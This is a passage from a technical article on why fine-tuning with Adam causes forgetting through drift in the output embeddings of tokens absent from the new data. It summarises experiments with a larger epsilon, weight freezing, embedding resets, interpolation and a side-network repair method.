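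Each input embedding represents a token the model reads, and changes only when that token appears in the training data. In five models with separate input and output embeddings, 35–51% of the input-embedding weights received no gradient during training on Korean, while every output-embedding weight received some.

### How Adam enlarges the steps

Under plain gradient descent, a tiny gradient causes a tiny step. Adam largely removes this difference through its two running averages, *m* of the gradient *g* and *v* of its square:

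$$m_k = \beta_1 m_{k-1} + (1-\beta_1)g_k, \qquad v_k = \beta_2 v_{k-1} + (1-\beta_2)g_k^2$$

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta_k\left(\frac{\hat m_k}{\sqrt{\hat v_k} + \varepsilon} + \lambda\theta_k\right)$$

The hats mark a correction for the early steps, when both averages are still close to their starting value of zero. The λ term is weight decay, and ε is a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero.

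If the gradient is the same at every step, $\hat m$ equals *g* and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ equals |*g*|. Without weight decay, the weight then moves at each step by the learning rate times |*g*|/(|*g*| + ε). For a gradient of 10⁻⁷ and the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, that fraction is 91%. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ cuts it to 0.1%.

| Size of a steady gradient | Step as a share of the learning rate, ε = 10⁻⁸ | Step as a share of the learning rate, ε = 10⁻⁴ |
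|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 91% | 0.1% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 99.9% | 9% |
| 10⁻³ | 100% | 91% |

A larger ε therefore almost stops the weights with the smallest gradients and barely slows those with large ones.

*Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) compared optimisers on a small language model whose training data contained only half of its 4,096 tokens. After training, the average log probability of the unused tokens was −13.5 with gradient descent and −27.4 with Adam, so they were typically about a million times less likely with Adam. For rare tokens that did occur, the probability predicted after training with Adam was only about 7% of their true frequency. Averaging the squared gradients over more steps almost removed this bias.

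If every output embedding moved by the same vector, all the scores would change equally and the probabilities would stay the same, so drift alone doesn't have to cause forgetting. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) shows that Adam can move the average output embedding but plain gradient descent can't, because the gradients of all tokens sum to zero. Kar points out that even this common shift is harmless in a model with separate input and output embeddings. The harm comes from uneven drift, since tokens that appear in the new data also get updates that raise their scores and absent tokens don't.

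### Locating the damage by freezing weights

Han and colleagues trained six models with up to 1.4 billion weights on 40 million tokens of Korean. In each run they froze one group of weights, chosen by its place in the network and the typical size of its gradients. They measured forgetting as the average rise in loss on older kinds of text, such as English and code, and learning as the fall in loss on the new text.

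In five of the six models, freezing the output-embedding weights with the smallest gradients removed 31–51% of the forgetting without reducing learning. Freezing weights with equally small gradients in the input embeddings or in the rest of the network had almost no effect. The rest of the network has few weights with gradients that small, so the researchers also froze as many weights there as they had frozen in the output embeddings. That removed at most 12% of the forgetting. The sixth, Pythia-160M, collapsed at its chosen learning rate but showed the same pattern at a lower one.

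Forgetting also occurs outside the output embeddings. Freezing weights with larger gradients in the rest of the network prevented up to 57% of the forgetting, but also up to 41% of the learning. By contrast, a developer can protect the output embeddings of absent tokens with almost no downside.

The amount of damage depends on the vocabulary of the new text. At the same learning rate, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters forgot roughly twice as much after training on Korean as after training on code. A developer can estimate the risk before training by counting how many words in the old text are rare in the new text. In all three models tested, this count correctly ranked mathematics, code and Korean by how much forgetting they caused, but it didn't reliably predict which model would forget most.

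### Raising ε during training

The proposed remedy is to set ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output embeddings and leave it at the usual value elsewhere. Han and colleagues tested this on Korean in eight models with between 160 million and 12 billion weights. It removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting in the seven stable settings, and on average the models learned at least as much Korean as with the usual ε. But across six individual runs of the 410-million-weight Pythia model, the reduction in forgetting ranged from 4.6% to 46.6%, and in two of them the model also learned less Korean.

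The larger ε works alongside replay. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, 1% replay alone removed 27.7% of the forgetting, the larger ε alone removed 69.5%, and the two together removed 79.8%. The larger ε also helps when LoRA trains the output embeddings, which it usually leaves frozen. Training them in a LoRA run increased the rise in the old loss from 0.12 to 2.82, and the larger ε reduced it to 0.25.

Fine-tuning on a familiar language leaves less for this method to fix. The method removed only 6–15% of the forgetting when the new data was English instructions, compared with 30–43% for Korean instructions. It would probably have done little for a case like the office assistant, unless the company's documents had an unusual vocabulary.

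### Restoring the embeddings afterwards

Han and colleagues compared the two timings by training Qwen2.5-0.5B on Korean with 1% replay. Raising ε during training removed 72.1% of the forgetting and increased learning by 0.3%. They also trained with the usual ε and then reset the embeddings of all the tokens that had never been the correct next token. They tried this at six points in the run, and it made forgetting worse every time, by 12.3% after 6.7 million tokens and by 68.7% after 40 million. Moving the embeddings only about a fifth of the way back reduced forgetting by at most 3.5%.

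To explain this, the researchers took three models trained without replay and split the drift of the absent tokens into a shared direction and a remainder specific to each token. Removing the shared part reduced learning but left forgetting almost unchanged. Removing the remainder multiplied forgetting by 1.6 to 2.4, so they conclude that it contains adjustments that protect the old abilities. The loss did not directly reward such protection in these runs, which suggests that it was a by-product of training.

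That can't be the whole explanation, because resetting an embedding removes both parts of its drift. If nothing else had changed, the reset would have returned the model to its original state. Other weights must therefore have changed in a way that no longer suited the original embeddings, which could be the output embeddings of other tokens, the rest of the network, or both. Han and colleagues looked for such a change in the rest of the network and found a weak sign of it, below the threshold they had set in advance.

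An invented example shows how the other output embeddings could be responsible. Suppose an English sentence has two plausible next words. The correct one scores 5 and a rarer one scores 3, so their probabilities are 88% and 12%. Training on Korean lowers both scores by 3, so their relative probabilities stay the same. The developer then resets only the rarer word, because the correct one occurred a few times in the Korean data. The scores are now 2 for the correct word and 3 for the rarer one, and the correct word's probability drops to 27%.

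### Moving all the weights part of the way back

Interpolation avoids this mismatch by moving every weight towards its original value by the same proportion:

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the original model and $\theta_1$ the fine-tuned one. In the same Qwen setting, an α of 0.95 recovered 11.4% of the forgetting and lost 1.0% of the learning. An α of 0.5 recovered 81.0% but lost 29.9%. Interpolation needs no data or training, and the developer can choose α after testing several values. But it removes useful changes along with harmful ones, so it can't match the result of raising ε during training.

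Han and colleagues didn't test a repair run, and editing weights is different from retraining them, so none of this shows that correction after training fails. A repair run on English text would adjust all the weights together, including any that had adapted to the drift. By the gradient formula, it would also push up the score of each correct English token, most strongly where the model had made that token very unlikely. But tokens missing from the corrective data would still only be pushed down, so a repair set with a narrow vocabulary might leave some of the damage in place or add to it.

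### A repair pathway beside the frozen weights

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, correct a model after fine-tuning without changing its weights. They attach a small side network, about 0.13% of the model's size, that reads the model's internal states and computes a correction. The corrected state is

$$h_{\text{repaired}} = h + g(x)\,h_{\text{side}}$$

where $g(x)$ is a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the prompt *x*. The researchers train the gate to open for general prompts and close for prompts from the fine-tuning domain, where the model then gives its usual fine-tuned answers.

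Training a side network for every model would be expensive, so they train another network to generate one:

1. They fine-tune copies of one base model on nine different tasks and train a side network for each copy.
2. They record how each copy's internal states differ from the base model's on 150 general prompts.
3. The generator learns to produce a suitable side network from these differences.
4. For a model fine-tuned on a new task, the generator produces a side network in under a minute, without further training or any examples of that task.

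The table shows average scores on 15 general benchmarks, calculated from the published results for three tasks that the generator had not seen.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.3 | 54.0 | 61.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.1 | 45.3 | 51.2 |

Before the repair, the fine-tuned models kept about 82% of the base models' general score. The repair raised the combined figure to 93.4%, and the repaired models kept 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' score on the tasks they were fine-tuned on. The repair recovered roughly three quarters of the general-score points lost in fine-tuning for Qwen and half for Llama.

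Some of the gain is new learning, because the side networks were trained on labelled examples for the same 15 benchmarks. After being fine-tuned on legal contracts and then repaired, Qwen scored 65.4 on a set of difficult science questions, up from 51.4 before fine-tuning. When the researchers kept the gate fully open, the general score rose further but performance on the fine-tuning tasks fell.

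*HyperRepair* shows that correction after training can restore general abilities while preserving a new skill. However, its models were fine-tuned with LoRA on other layers, which left their output embeddings unchanged, so the paper doesn't show that such a correction can undo drift in those embeddings.

### Does the optimiser decide where the damage occurs?

The small associative-memory network that Palit and colleagues used to study hidden facts behaved differently. Its output weights for the old answers changed by only about 5% during the collapse in recall and 10% by the end of training, while the weights for the half of the vocabulary that contained the new answers changed by more than 60%. The researchers trained this network with plain gradient descent, which makes smaller updates to an old answer's weights as that answer's probability falls. With Adam, those weights might have kept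 changing.

This explanation is an inference, since neither study changed only the optimiser, and other evidence suggests it is incomplete. Palit and colleagues trained OLMo 2 with a form of Adam, and the edit that restored many of its old facts left the output embeddings untouched. The new data may matter as much as the optimiser, because those facts were in English, while the Korean text left much of the English vocabulary unused. Retraining the associative-memory network on the same facts with Adam would show how much of the difference comes from the optimiser.
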